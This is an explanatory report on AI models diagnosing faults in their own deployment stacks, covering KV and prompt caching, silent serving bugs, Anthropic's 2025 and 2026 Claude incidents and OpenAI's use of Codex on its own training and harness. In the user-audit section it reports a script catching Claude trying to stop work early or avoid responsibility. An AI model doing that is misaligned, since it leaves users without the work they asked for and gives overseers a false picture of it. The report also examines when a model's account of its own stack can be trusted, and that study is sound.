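# Relying on AI systems to diagnose failures in their own deployment stack

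## The layers beneath a deployed model and what it takes to diagnose them

AI companies now use their own models to investigate why those models are slow, unavailable or giving worse answers than before. The cause is often in the deployment stack, which is everything between the trained model and its user, including the hardware, the software that runs the model, the caches, request routing, the prompts and the surrounding product code. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, an engineer can give Claude an alert from Claude's own servers and ask what broke. OpenAI's engineers ask similar questions of Codex, the company's coding agent.

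Engineers who use a model to diagnose failures in its own deployment stack need to know how often it names the right fault. They also need to know how far they can rely on its answer when the model runs on the system it is investigating, takes instructions from that system, or is repairing the tests and monitors that apply to it. Both depend a good deal on which layer failed and what evidence the failure left.

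### The path of a request

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent why a test is failing. The question goes first to the harness, the product code that assembles the model's context, calls its tools and manages its history. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the Codex harness builds a list: standing instructions, definitions of the tools the model may call, a note on file permissions and network access, any instructions the user has saved, the current directory, and finally the question. The standing instructions that the operator places before the user's text are called the system prompt.

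The model returns either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as running the test. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the list and sends the whole list again. One question can take hundreds of these rounds. The model retains nothing between requests, so each request has to carry the full conversation, as Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* explains for the company's coding agent. When the conversation grows too long, the harness replaces it with a summary. A harness that drops a message or summarizes badly will make answers worse even if the model is working correctly.

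The request travels from the harness to the provider's servers. In the 2026 conference talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Anthropic reliability engineer Alex Palcuie describes it passing through edge servers, then frontends that check quotas and decide whether to admit it, before it reaches the machines whose accelerators do the computing. Those accelerators and the software that runs the model on them form the serving layer, and engineers call its work inference. Many machines can usually serve the same model, so a router has to pick one. *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026) notes that routers act on periodic snapshots of queue lengths and memory use, which may be out of date by the time the request arrives.

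The chosen machine handles the request in two phases. Prefill processes the whole prompt at once and yields the first token, a word or fragment of a word. Decode then produces the rest of the answer one token at a time. Gordic explains in *Inside vLLM*, a guide to a widely used open-source serving engine, that computing speed usually limits prefill while memory speed limits decode, because each decode step must load all the model's weights to compute one token. According to *BridgeKV* (2026), prefill largely sets the wait before the first token and decode sets the pace after it. A slow start and a stuttering stream are therefore clues to different faults. Some operators run the phases on separate groups of machines, which adds a transfer between them that can also fail. The tokens stream back to the harness, which shows the user an answer or carries out the next tool call.

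### The KV cache and prompt caching

For every token, each attention layer of the model computes two vectors, a key and a value, which the model uses when processing later tokens. These vectors do not change once computed, so the server can store them in a KV cache. Without the cache, it would have to reprocess the entire text for each new token, which takes about TS + T²/2 token computations for a prompt of S tokens and an answer of T tokens. The cache reduces this to roughly S + T.

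The cache takes up a lot of memory. By Gordic's formula, each token needs 2 × (number of key-value heads) × (size of each head) × (bytes per number) in every layer. A model with 80 layers, 8 heads of size 128 and two-byte numbers would need about a third of a megabyte per token, or more than 3 gigabytes for a conversation of 10,000 tokens. The engine also has to read the cache for all earlier tokens at every decode step. According to *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of cache management, the cache's size grows only linearly with the length of the text, but the total amount read during decode grows as TS + T², where S is the number of tokens in the prompt and T the number generated. If memory runs out, the engine pauses some unfinished requests and later has to recompute or reload their caches.

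Prompt caching extends the idea across requests by reusing the KV cache whenever a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one. Agents benefit greatly because each round repeats nearly all of the previous one. In vLLM, the engine cuts a prompt into blocks of 16 tokens and computes a fingerprint for each block from its tokens and the previous block's fingerprint. It then looks for the longest run of fingerprints that it already holds. Changing one token near the start changes every later fingerprint, so the match must be exact from the first token onward. Anthropic's commercial service follows the same rule. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives the order of the text as tool definitions, then the system prompt, then messages. Editing a tool definition invalidates the cache for all three, while editing a message leaves the cache for the tools and system prompt valid.

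Prefix caching can save a good deal of money. OpenAI charges 1.25 times its ordinary input price to store a prefix on its recent models and, on most of them, a tenth of that ordinary price to reuse it. At those rates, processing a shared prefix for ten requests costs 2.15 times as much as one uncached pass, instead of 10 times. Stored entries expire by default after 5 minutes without use at Anthropic and after at least 30 minutes on OpenAI's recent models. OpenAI also keeps entries on individual machines, so a request benefits only if the router sends it to a machine that holds the right one.

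Caching faults are hard to diagnose because the symptom and the cause tend to be in different layers. Bolin recounts that Codex's early support for external tools listed them in an inconsistent order. The prompts meant the same thing, but their openings no longer matched, so the servers reprocessed text they had already handled. Someone monitoring only the servers would have seen the extra work but not its cause. Anthropic's service processes a prompt below the minimum cacheable length without caching it and returns no error. A large loss of cached data forces the servers to repeat prefill for many conversations at once, and the surge of extra work can look like a shortage of capacity. A bug affecting idle sessions was among the faults that degraded Claude Code in spring 2026.

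### Loud failures and silent degradation

Engineers investigating an incident have a few kinds of evidence. Logs record individual events. Metrics are running measurements such as the error rate or the typical delay. A trace follows one request through every service that handled it. Engineers also have the history of recent changes to code and configuration, and complaints from users.

How much diagnostic evidence exists depends on how the system failed. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) separates loud failures, which trigger standard monitoring through error codes, crashes or timeouts, from silent ones, which return HTTP 200 (the web's code for success) with damaged content. A loud failure often leaves a stack trace showing the file and line where the program stopped. Silent degradation, a fault that makes answers worse without raising an error, leaves logs full of successful requests.

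One of Pandey and Singh's own bugs shows how this happens. Two processes were serving the same conversation at the same time. Each read the history, added a turn, called the model and wrote the history back, and whichever finished last overwrote the other's turn. The model then answered from an incomplete conversation. Error rates, delays and health checks all stayed normal, and Pandey and Singh noticed only because they happened to be testing how consistently the model kept its persona. They conclude that the most serious failures in this kind of infrastructure are silent. Their catalogue is weak evidence for that, because only two of its five entries are silent and both authors work for a company in the gateway business. It does show that such faults can get past ordinary monitoring.

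*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. In 14.5% of the serious incidents analysed in depth, the service returned invalid output without reporting an error. People, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of all the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for other cloud services. Some of that gap is probably because nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview. But monitors adapted from older kinds of service were also poorly suited to judging whether an answer was any good.

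When a fault is silent, the history of changes may be the best evidence left. OpenAI's *Prompt cache diagnostics* describes a simple diagnostic that uses this evidence by comparing a request with an earlier one and reporting why the cache did not match. In its worked example, a developer renames a tool from "get_time" to "get_date", and the diagnostic reports changed tools as the reason 5,629 tokens were not reused. However, the comparison needs a sensible baseline, and it returns only the first reason it finds, which can leave a second fault unreported.

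### From detection to prevention

People often use "diagnosis" to cover several jobs in incident work, and doing one well does not guarantee doing the next well. Detection is noticing that something is wrong. Fault localization identifies the component, change or line of code where the failure originates. Root cause analysis explains how that fault led to the visible symptom. Mitigation restores the service, and prevention stops the same kind of failure from recurring.

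Google's Gemma 3 model lost nearly 30% of its accuracy on a standard benchmark when the vLLM engine served it. vLLM's developers detected the drop but then spent months on wrong explanations, according to *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The engine was limiting attention to nearby tokens in every layer, when it should have done so only in some. The paper collects 90 such silent errors from vLLM and a rival engine, SGLang, and studies the 70 that developers had resolved. The causes produce wrong answers that look much the same, but they were spread across engine code, model definitions, low-level accelerator routines and rounding errors, with no category above 31%.

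Their remedy, Ekka, is an automated system that uses a language model to compare the suspect engine with a trusted implementation, component by component. For each component it computes

R = ‖X_T − Y_R‖ / (‖X_R − Y_R‖ + ε)

where X_T is the suspect engine's output, X_R is the trusted implementation's output at the same low numerical precision, Y_R is the trusted output at full precision, and ε is a small constant. The denominator measures ordinary rounding error, so R stays near 1 for a healthy component. In the tests, faulty components ranged from about 3 to over 1,000. Ekka blames the earliest component after which the ratio stays high. Running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, it found the faulty component in 80% of first attempts across 17 real bugs, with three suspects allowed per attempt, and clearly beat two general-purpose coding agents that used the same model. This is strong localization, but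 under favourable conditions. The bugs were reproducible and a correct implementation existed for comparison. Gu and colleagues say that the method suits concurrency bugs poorly, which would rule out the overwritten conversation turns. Ekka also stops at the component and leaves the faulty line for someone else to find.

Engineers can mitigate an incident without knowing its cause. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the serious incidents that Chen and colleagues studied, yet engineers resolved only 7.6% of incidents by changing code. They rolled back a recent change in 15.2% of cases and improvised in 22.4%, and another 19.7% of incidents cleared up by themselves. Mitigating first is sensible in an outage, because a rollback takes minutes and a proper fix has to go through testing. But it makes an AI investigator harder to judge. If a model attributes the errors to the latest release and they stop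 after engineers roll it back, the diagnosis may have been right, or the restart may have cleared an unrelated fault.

Prevention is even further off. Palcuie treats it as separate from the initial response because it requires redesigning the system so that a whole class of incident cannot occur.

### What fails in a large serving system

The most detailed count of what breaks comes from another Microsoft team. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, analysed all 156 high-severity incidents between April and June 2025 in a hyperscale service, meaning one that runs across a very large cloud. Engineers assigned each incident to one of four causes.

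| Cause | Incidents | Share | Most common forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | 94 | 60% | Timeouts, exhausted resources, crashes |
| Infrastructure | 31 | 20% | Misconfigured deployment templates, bad machines |
| Model configuration | 25 | 16% | Missing or wrong request headers |
| Operations | 6 | 4% | Rollout problems, misconfigured alerts |

Faults in the KV cache accounted for about 5% of the engine failures. Automatic checks caught 115 of the 156 incidents, or 74%, before any customer reported them.

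The most common response, in 75 incidents (48%), was to watch without intervening, usually because the problem was temporary or the system was recovering on its own. Engineers made an urgent change to code or configuration in 44 (28%), added capacity in 15 (10%), restarted machines in 14 (9%), rerouted traffic in 7 (4%) and deleted a deployment in one. Language-model tools already helped with triage, but most incidents still needed a human decision. In May, a quarter of the incidents took more than about 49 hours to mitigate.

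These shares provide a baseline for judging claims of accuracy. On this sample, a tool that always blamed the inference engine would have named the right category in 60% of cases, and one that always advised waiting would have matched the engineers almost half the time. A diagnosis has to be much more specific than either of these to be useful.

The sample also has a large gap. Ranganathan and colleagues list an HTTP error code for all 156 incidents. A few involved invalid output, but a model that gave plausible, slightly worse answers for three weeks would not appear in these figures. Where an incident had several causes, the engineers recorded whichever appeared first in its summary, so the categories are less distinct than they look from the percentages. When the team labelled 31 incidents a second time, about 90% of the labels matched. The labelling was therefore consistent, but the original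 postmortems (the written accounts of each incident) could still have had the cause wrong.

### Three arrangements behind "the model diagnosed itself"

A headline such as "Claude debugs Claude" could describe any of three quite different situations.

In the simplest case, a user asks a misbehaving model what is wrong with it and gives it no tools. The model has only its training and the text in its context. Anthropic's service, for example, returns cache statistics to the calling program alongside the answer, so the model does not receive them unless the harness passes them on. Similarly, if a turn is missing from the conversation the model receives, the model will not find a gap where it used to be. Its account of the fault may be a reasonable guess, but the model has not inspected the servers.

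A healthy copy with access to logs, metrics and source code is in a much better position, close to that of a human engineer with the same access. It hardly matters that the copy shares a name with the failing system. Gu and colleagues used a Claude model to find faults in software serving Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, and the method would work the same way on software serving Claude. The copy's accuracy depends mostly on ordinary debugging skill and good evidence.

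Relying on a copy of the model to investigate a fault is risky when the copy runs on the faulty stack. If the fault is obvious, the investigator may go down too, and according to Palcuie's speaker biography, the job includes having to "fix Claude without Claude". A silent fault is arguably worse, because the same bug that drops turns from customers' conversations could drop a page of logs from the investigation, and the resulting report would read as fluently as ever. Engineers can lower the risk by running the investigator on separate servers or by using another company's model. But early in an incident they may not know which servers and models the fault has reached, and so may not know whether the copy they are consulting is healthy.

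## The Claude Code faults of spring 2026 and Anthropic's inference bugs of 2025

Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of silent degradation in its own stack. The 2025 faults were in the serving layer, and the 2026 faults were in the harness and system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent. Both times, users complained before Anthropic could confirm that anything was wrong. The 2026 account also describes a small experiment that tested whether Claude could have caught one of the bugs by reviewing the code.

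### Three serving bugs in the summer of 2025

On August 5, 2025, a routing error began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) links the error to the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), reports that the error affected a small percentage of requests at first and that its impact grew from August 29. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

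A separate problem began on August 25, when a configuration mistake on servers using Google's TPU accelerators started corrupting token generation. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2. Some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*.

The remaining bug was in XLA, the compiler that turns programs into machine code for TPUs. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the server can restrict the choice to the k most probable, a method called top-k. XLA produced faulty code for a fast, approximate version of top-k. For almost two weeks, this code sometimes caused Haiku 3.5 to choose worse tokens than it should have.

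Anthropic was slow to separate the bugs partly because they overlapped. A Sonnet 4 user in late August could run into both the routing error and the corrupted output. Each bug also produced different symptoms, at different rates, on the Amazon Trainium chips and Nvidia GPUs that Anthropic uses to serve Claude. The company had previously reported a serving bug that affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted at the time in *Anthropic status*.

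Simon Willison quotes the company on two further obstacles in *Anthropic*, a later post about the September postmortem. Its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a run affected by the bugs could still pass. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, and those conversations held the evidence they needed. InfoQ quotes a software developer, Mike Hearn, who was surprised that Anthropic's test for the compiler bug only printed its outputs and that the promised remedies relied on more evaluations. The criticism seems fair, because engineers can check a top-k routine exactly against a known answer, whereas a benchmark may need thousands of tasks to detect a small loss of quality. Lower benchmark scores on otherwise plausible text were also the most common symptom of the open-source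 serving bugs that Gu and colleagues studied, at 43.8%.

Compiler bugs can disappear when engineers inspect them. *XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Google. To save time, the compiler merges many operations into one and keeps the intermediate numbers inside the processor. One program calculated rounding errors by rounding numbers to 16 bits and subtracting the results from the originals. The compiler skipped the rounding, so all 131,072 answers came out as zero. When engineers split the merged operation to see the intermediate numbers, the chip stored them in 16-bit memory, which restored the rounding and made the bug disappear. The team found the bug by halting the chip partway through the intact operation and reading its registers.

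Google now runs teams of AI agents that write test programs, compare the TPU's results with a trusted reference and draft fixes for human maintainers to approve. The wider project, which also uses conventional automated testing, has led to fixes for more than 142 compiler bugs, most of them silent. Without guidance, the agents mostly found crashes, which are the easiest failures to recognize, so engineers had to steer them towards silent errors. False alarms were also a problem, and Cano and colleagues say that even a 5% false-positive rate prevents adoption, because engineers who waste hours on a false alarm stop reading the alerts. A correct alert also helps only if someone acts on it. Google's tests flagged one fault a few days before a customer reported a hundredfold drop in its evaluation metrics, but the fix was not yet in place.

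This is good evidence that AI can find silent serving faults before users do. But as with Ekka, the method needs a correct answer to compare against, and Anthropic's engineers had nothing like that for Claude Code in 2026.

### Three changes to Claude Code

On April 23, 2026, Anthropic traced more than a month of complaints about Claude Code to three changes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the dates of the changes and the models affected. The changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, but not the API or the serving layer.

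| Change | In effect | Models | Reported symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Less intelligent answers |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning after an idle hour | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd tool choices |
| Length limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse coding |

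At least one of the changes was in effect for about 41 of the 47 days from March 4 to April 20, but their effects depended on how a person used Claude Code. Someone who had set the effort to high and never left a session idle would have noticed nothing until April 16, while a user who kept the default and often returned to old sessions would have had two problems at once from March 26 and some relief in the second week of April.

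Anthropic began investigating in early March, when only the effort change had shipped, so even a correct diagnosis then would have been out of date by the end of the month. At first the company found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and neither internal use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. Some users told Fortune (2026) that they felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response, and several cancelled their subscriptions.

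### The lower reasoning effort

The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, Claude Code used high effort by default. Some users found that the model occasionally reasoned for so long that the program appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results with much less waiting on most tasks, so the company made it the default and announced the change in a dialog box.

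The software worked as Anthropic intended, so a code reviewer would have found no defect to report. Anthropic had misjudged what users wanted, and it later called its choice "the wrong tradeoff". The company added startup notices and a more visible effort selector, but most users stayed on medium effort.

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, had earlier defended medium effort as a "sweet spot" between intelligence and cost. One user replied that they had not known about the change until output quality "nosedived", and estimated that they had lost a day's work because of it. Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. An AI investigator with access to the release history could have listed the change as a possible cause within minutes. Deciding that it was a mistake required evidence about users' preferences, which the existing evaluations did not provide.

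### How an idle hour erased earlier reasoning

Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation history with its edits and tool calls, so on later turns the model can use its earlier reasons as well as its earlier actions. Keeping the reasoning makes the history longer. This matters most after a break long enough for the session's cache to expire, because the servers then have to process the whole history again.

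Anthropic changed the harness so that, when a session had been idle for more than an hour, it would send the API an instruction to keep only the latest block of reasoning. The harness was supposed to do this once and then return to sending the full reasoning history. Because of a bug, it repeated the instruction with every request until the user closed the program.

The table below shows a simplified session with one block of reasoning per turn. R1 is the reasoning from turn 1, R2 is from turn 2, and so on. The user takes a long break after turn 3, and the example assumes that anything deleted when the user returns stays deleted.

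| Turn | Earlier reasoning the model should receive | Earlier reasoning it received |
|---|---|---|
| 3, before the break | R1, R2 | R1, R2 |
| 4, after the break | R3 | R3 |
| 5 | R3, R4 | R4 |
| 6 | R3, R4, R5 | R5 |
| 7 | R3, R4, R5, R6 | R6 |

Turn 4 is the same in both columns, so a tester who resumed an old session, sent one message and got a sensible answer would have seen the feature working as designed.

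Suppose that at turn 4 Claude traces a failing test to a time zone setting and rules out the database. At turn 5 it edits the setting. By turn 6 the history still contains the edit and all command output, but not the reasoning that ruled out the database. Claude may check the database again, or undo an edit whose purpose is no longer clear. This looks like forgetfulness to the user, although the model is working normally on an incomplete record. Conclusions that Claude had also written in its visible replies would have survived, which may partly explain why the symptoms were so uneven.

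The problem got worse if the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, because the harness counted the message as a new turn and dropped the reasoning from the current turn too.

The bug also interfered with prompt caching. The request at turn 5 no longer contained R3, so it stopped matching the cached text where R3 had been, and the servers had to reprocess everything after that point. The same happened with R4 at turn 6. Anthropic believes these repeated cache misses explain why users were reaching their usage limits sooner than expected. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), a user's analysis of Claude Code logs, gives the price of Claude Opus on Amazon's cloud as $18.75 per million tokens stored in the cache and $1.50 per million reused. At those prices, a token that misses the cache and has to be stored again costs 12.5 times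 as much as one that hits it. Subscription limits may not follow those prices exactly, but a long session would still use up the user's allowance much faster.

The change was meant to save users money. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports an extreme case Cherny described, in which a user returns after an hour to a session of 900,000 tokens. Even without the bug, the next message would miss the cache completely and use a significant percentage of the user's limit. Anthropic was trying to reduce the tokens used by that one message but instead caused cache misses on every turn. One Hacker News commenter suspected that the real aim was to cut the company's own costs. Anthropic mentions both waiting time and the user's cost, but processing fewer tokens would also have helped the company, so its motives are hard to separate.

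### Why reviews, tests and internal use missed the bug

The change got through several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and Anthropic's everyday use of its own product. Anthropic says the bug was at the intersection of Claude Code's context management, the API and extended thinking. A reviewer who read only the harness code would have seen a valid API instruction. To recognize the problem, they would also have had to know what the API would do with that instruction on later turns and why the model needed the missing text.

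The bug was also hard to catch with automated tests. A test had to simulate an idle hour, continue for at least two more turns and inspect what the model received. Claude kept answering despite the bug, so checking for a response would not have been enough.

Idle sessions were routine for at least one customer, although Anthropic calls them a "corner case" and they may have been one in its tests. Simon Willison wrote in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) that he had 11 such sessions open when the postmortem appeared and had recently closed dozens more. He estimated that he spent more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones.

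Two unrelated experiments then hid the bug from the engineers looking for it. One was an internal experiment with message queuing on the servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's thinking and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers did not see it even when they tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

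An AI investigator working in the same environment would have faced the same obstacle. It could have resumed a session, seen that the reasoning was preserved, and ruled out the correct explanation. Better debugging skill would not have helped much unless it also asked how the test environment differed from a customer's. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact public build, which directly addresses this problem.

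Bugs that span several components may also be getting harder for any one person to spot. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude was writing about 90% of Claude Code by October 2026, and that the team said nobody keeps a complete mental model of the code. Human and automated reviewers then depend even more on seeing the relevant code.

### What the back-test shows

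Anthropic's Code Review tool sends a team of Claude agents to look for bugs in a pull request (a proposed code change). *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* says Anthropic uses it on nearly every pull request. During the investigation, engineers back-tested the tool on the pull requests that had caused the faults. Opus 4.7 found the idle-session bug when given the code repositories needed for full context, but Opus 4.6 did not.

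This shows that the bug was visible in the code and that a Claude model could find it without a user's complaint or a reproduction. It also suggests that adding repositories would not have been enough in March, because the older model missed the bug and Anthropic did not release Opus 4.7 until April 16. But Anthropic does not report whether Opus 4.7 could have found the bug without the extra repositories, so it is unclear how much of the success came from the better model and how much from the better context.

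The comparison also covers only one bug. Anthropic does not give the number of attempts, and a model that finds this bug one time in twenty could still have found it on the first try. One success and one failure are far too few to measure the difference between two reviewers.

The choice of material also made the task easier, because the engineers already knew which pull requests were to blame and gave those to the reviewer. That is reasonable as a test of routine review, since the tool reads nearly every change anyway. But the number of false alarms on harmless changes also matters in routine review, and Anthropic does not report it. As a test of incident diagnosis, it leaves out most of the work, which is finding the faulty change among all those that shipped. If, for example, 300 changes had shipped in the relevant weeks and the reviewer had wrongly flagged 5% of them, engineers would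 have had to investigate 15 harmless changes along with the faulty one, and the masking experiments would have made it hard to tell them apart.

In a passage quoted by the link blog skybrian, Anthropic also describes a broader back-test, which estimates that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Catching a third would be valuable, since all of these bugs had reached production, but it is a much lower rate than the single success with Opus 4.7 might suggest. Again, there is no count of false alarms.

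By July 2026 the Claude Code team was relying more heavily on Code Review. In Simon Willison's (2026) *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, team member Cat Wu says that it now handles some changes to the product's outer layers without a human reviewer, though people still review the most critical parts. After an incident, the team adjusts the tool to catch the pull request responsible and adds that pull request to a permanent test set. This should stop the same kind of bug from getting through twice, but the score on that set will tend to overstate how well the tool finds new bugs, because the team has already tuned it on those examples.

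### The length limit and prompt ablation

Opus 4.7 tends to write more than its predecessor, which helps it on hard problems but uses more tokens. Before the launch, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions. The company released the new prompt and the new model together on April 16, so users who switched to Opus 4.7 that day could not easily tell which of the two caused worse results.

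Anthropic found the problem through ablation, running a broader set of evaluations with and without individual lines of the system prompt. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limits on April 20. The company does not explain why the limits lowered performance. One plausible reason is that models often use the text between tool calls to record their plans and check what they have just read.

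A drop of this size is easy to miss. Suppose that the old prompt passes 70% of coding tasks and the new one passes 67%. The usual formula for the number of independent tasks needed per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates. The value 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (known as 80% power). Here the bracket is 0.21 + 0.2211 = 0.4311 and the squared difference is 0.0009, so n is about 3,750. With 200 tasks per version, the test would detect the drop only about one time in ten. If "3%" means 3% of the original score, so that 70% falls to 67.9%, each version needs about 7,600 tasks.

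Engineers need fewer tasks if they run both versions on the same ones and look only at those where the results differ. If the two prompts disagree on 10% of tasks, about 870 tasks are enough to detect the three-point drop. Running the same few tasks many times is less useful, because it reduces the randomness in each result but doesn't measure how the prompt would perform on other kinds of work.

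Testing every line can produce false alarms. Engineers who test 20 harmless lines at the 5% level should expect one on average. Anthropic says that one evaluation in a broader set showed the drop, but doesn't give the number of tasks or the margin of error, so the drop could be due to chance. The similar result on two models makes chance less likely. Removing the line was sensible either way, since restoring the old behaviour was easy.

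Ablating one line at a time can also miss the effects of lines in combination. Anthropic says the length limits hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes. A 40-line prompt has 780 pairs of lines, and testing each pair on thousands of tasks would be very expensive. When asked in July whether the team could be completely confident that a prompt change improved results, Wu told Willison, "We don't have complete confidence". The team now requires a designated owner to approve changes to the system prompt. It has also cut the prompt for its newest models by 80%, which leaves fewer instructions to interact.

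### The audit of 6,852 session files

While Anthropic was still investigating, one group of users made their own diagnosis. Stella Laurenzo filed it on GitHub in early April and Ben Vanik did the data analysis, according to Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026). The full report, which benvanik posted, covers 234,760 tool calls in 6,852 session files recorded between January 30 and April 1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the report by analysing logs of its own sessions, so here a model investigated the stack that runs it, using only the records on a customer's machine.

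Claude read 6.6 files for every edit up to February 12, but only 2.0 from March 8 to March 23. The share of edits to files that it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%, and users interrupted it more than six times as often per tool call. The report also estimates, from a signature attached to each block of reasoning, that the median length of these blocks had fallen by 67% by late February.

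benvanik blames a change that removed the reasoning from the session logs. Anthropic rolled it out between March 5 and March 12, and the decline in quality became obvious on March 8. bcherny replied that the change only hid the reasoning from users and did not affect how much the model did. He pointed to two other changes, the introduction in February of adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to reason, and the lower default effort in early March. The effort change came a day or so before the reasoning began to disappear from the logs, so the dates alone could not have shown which was responsible.

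Anthropic's postmortem later confirmed that users had been right about the decline, but it supports the audit less closely than InfoQ suggests when it says the symptoms "align closely" with all three causes. The audit's data ended on April 1, so they include only the first week of the idle-session bug and none of the period after the length limit appeared two weeks later. The number of files read per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of February 16, more than two weeks before the effort change. Adaptive thinking fits that date better, but Anthropic does not list it among the faults. The lower effort setting may well have made things worse in March, but none of the three changes can explain the earlier and larger part of the decline.

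Some of the decline may reflect changes in the work itself. In February the user ran one to three sessions at a time on two projects. In March the user ran five to ten or more at a time across ten projects, and API requests rose from 1,498 to 119,341. The good period is also a small sample. The percentages imply about 1,160 edits before February 13, compared with nearly 15,000 in the bad period. The much-quoted count of 173 times that a script caught Claude trying to stop early or avoid responsibility has no real baseline. The report lists zero cases before March 8, but the user wrote the script in response to the problem.

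Claude also read too much into the time of day. It tested whether Anthropic reduced reasoning when its servers were busy. After March 8, estimated reasoning was 17.7% lower outside working hours, the opposite of what the user community had suggested. Claude still concluded that the amount of reasoning depends on server load, citing a late-night recovery that includes a 1 a.m. figure from only 13 blocks. Anthropic's engineers could have checked this against server records. Claude had only the customer's logs, and it was much better at detecting the decline than at locating the cause.

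One of the report's requests is that Anthropic include the number of reasoning tokens with every API response, even when the reasoning itself is hidden. A customer could then see whether the model was reasoning less, instead of estimating it from signatures.

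## OpenAI's use of Codex on its own training runs, caches and prompts

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT‑5.3‑Codex, a coding model it called its first to be "instrumental in creating itself". According to *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the model's training run, and engineers used it to adapt the harness. When users ran into odd failures, engineers used Codex to find "context rendering bugs" and the causes of low cache hit rates. During the launch, the new model helped adjust the number of GPUs to match traffic and keep latency stable.

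Early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex worked on the training and deployment of later ones, so "creating itself" is a loose description. OpenAI credits the work on the prompt and cache faults to "Codex", the product, without naming the model, which may have been an older one.

Monitoring a training run (watching measurements such as the model's prediction error and machine health) also takes different skills from debugging it or writing harness code. OpenAI's later figures suggest that agents are much better at some of these jobs than others.

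### Finding a context-rendering bug

OpenAI does not define context rendering, but the term probably refers to the step that turns a stored conversation into the tokens the model reads. The harness keeps messages, tool calls and results as structured records, which software then has to order, label by author and convert into a single sequence. A bug at this step might drop a tool result, repeat a file or insert an out-of-date directory. The user would see a complete conversation while the model worked from a damaged one, much as in Anthropic's idle-session bug.

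An engineer or an agent can find such a bug by capturing the exact tokens that reached the model in an affected session and comparing them with what the stored records should have produced. A program can do the comparison, but deciding which differences matter is harder, because a prompt can differ slightly from the intended one and work just as well. Replaying the session with the difference removed helps, but the model's answers vary from run to run, so one better answer is only weak evidence that the difference mattered.

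### Tracing a low cache hit rate

The hit rate is the share of prompt tokens that the servers can reuse instead of processing again. If it falls from 90% to 60%, the share that needs processing rises from 10% to 40%, so the same traffic requires roughly four times the prefill work.

OpenAI does not say what had lowered the rate. An investigator would have had several possibilities to separate:

| Possible cause | Evidence that would point to it |
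|---|---|
| The harness changes text near the start of the prompt | Consecutive requests in one session differ early on |
| The router picks a different machine | The text matches, but the machine does not |
| Cached entries expire | Misses follow long pauses |
| Machines run out of cache memory | Misses follow short pauses, mostly on busy machines |
| Users start more new sessions | The hit rate within long sessions has not changed |

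This is a good job for an AI agent. The logs are plentiful, most of the comparisons are mechanical, and engineers can check the diagnosis quickly because the cache hit rate should recover once they fix the right thing. Anthropic's engineers had no comparable measure of whether Claude Code's answers were getting worse.

An agent that mistook a cache fault for a shortage of capacity would add GPUs. The extra GPUs would keep delays down, but they would be expensive and would hide the fault. OpenAI does not say whether GPT-5.3-Codex checked for such a fault, or how much control it had over the GPU clusters.

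### What the announcement leaves out

OpenAI does not report how many diagnoses were wrong or how many attempts were abandoned, so readers cannot calculate a success rate. It also does not say how much of the work the engineers did. Its description would fit an engineer who gave Codex a vague complaint and received the faulty line of code, but also one who already suspected the tool definitions and asked Codex to find the function that sorts them.

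The announcement has almost no information about time saved. The only duration it gives is for a different task, in which Codex summarized thousands of data points from alpha testing in under three minutes. OpenAI does not say how long a data scientist would have needed, or whether anyone checked the summary.

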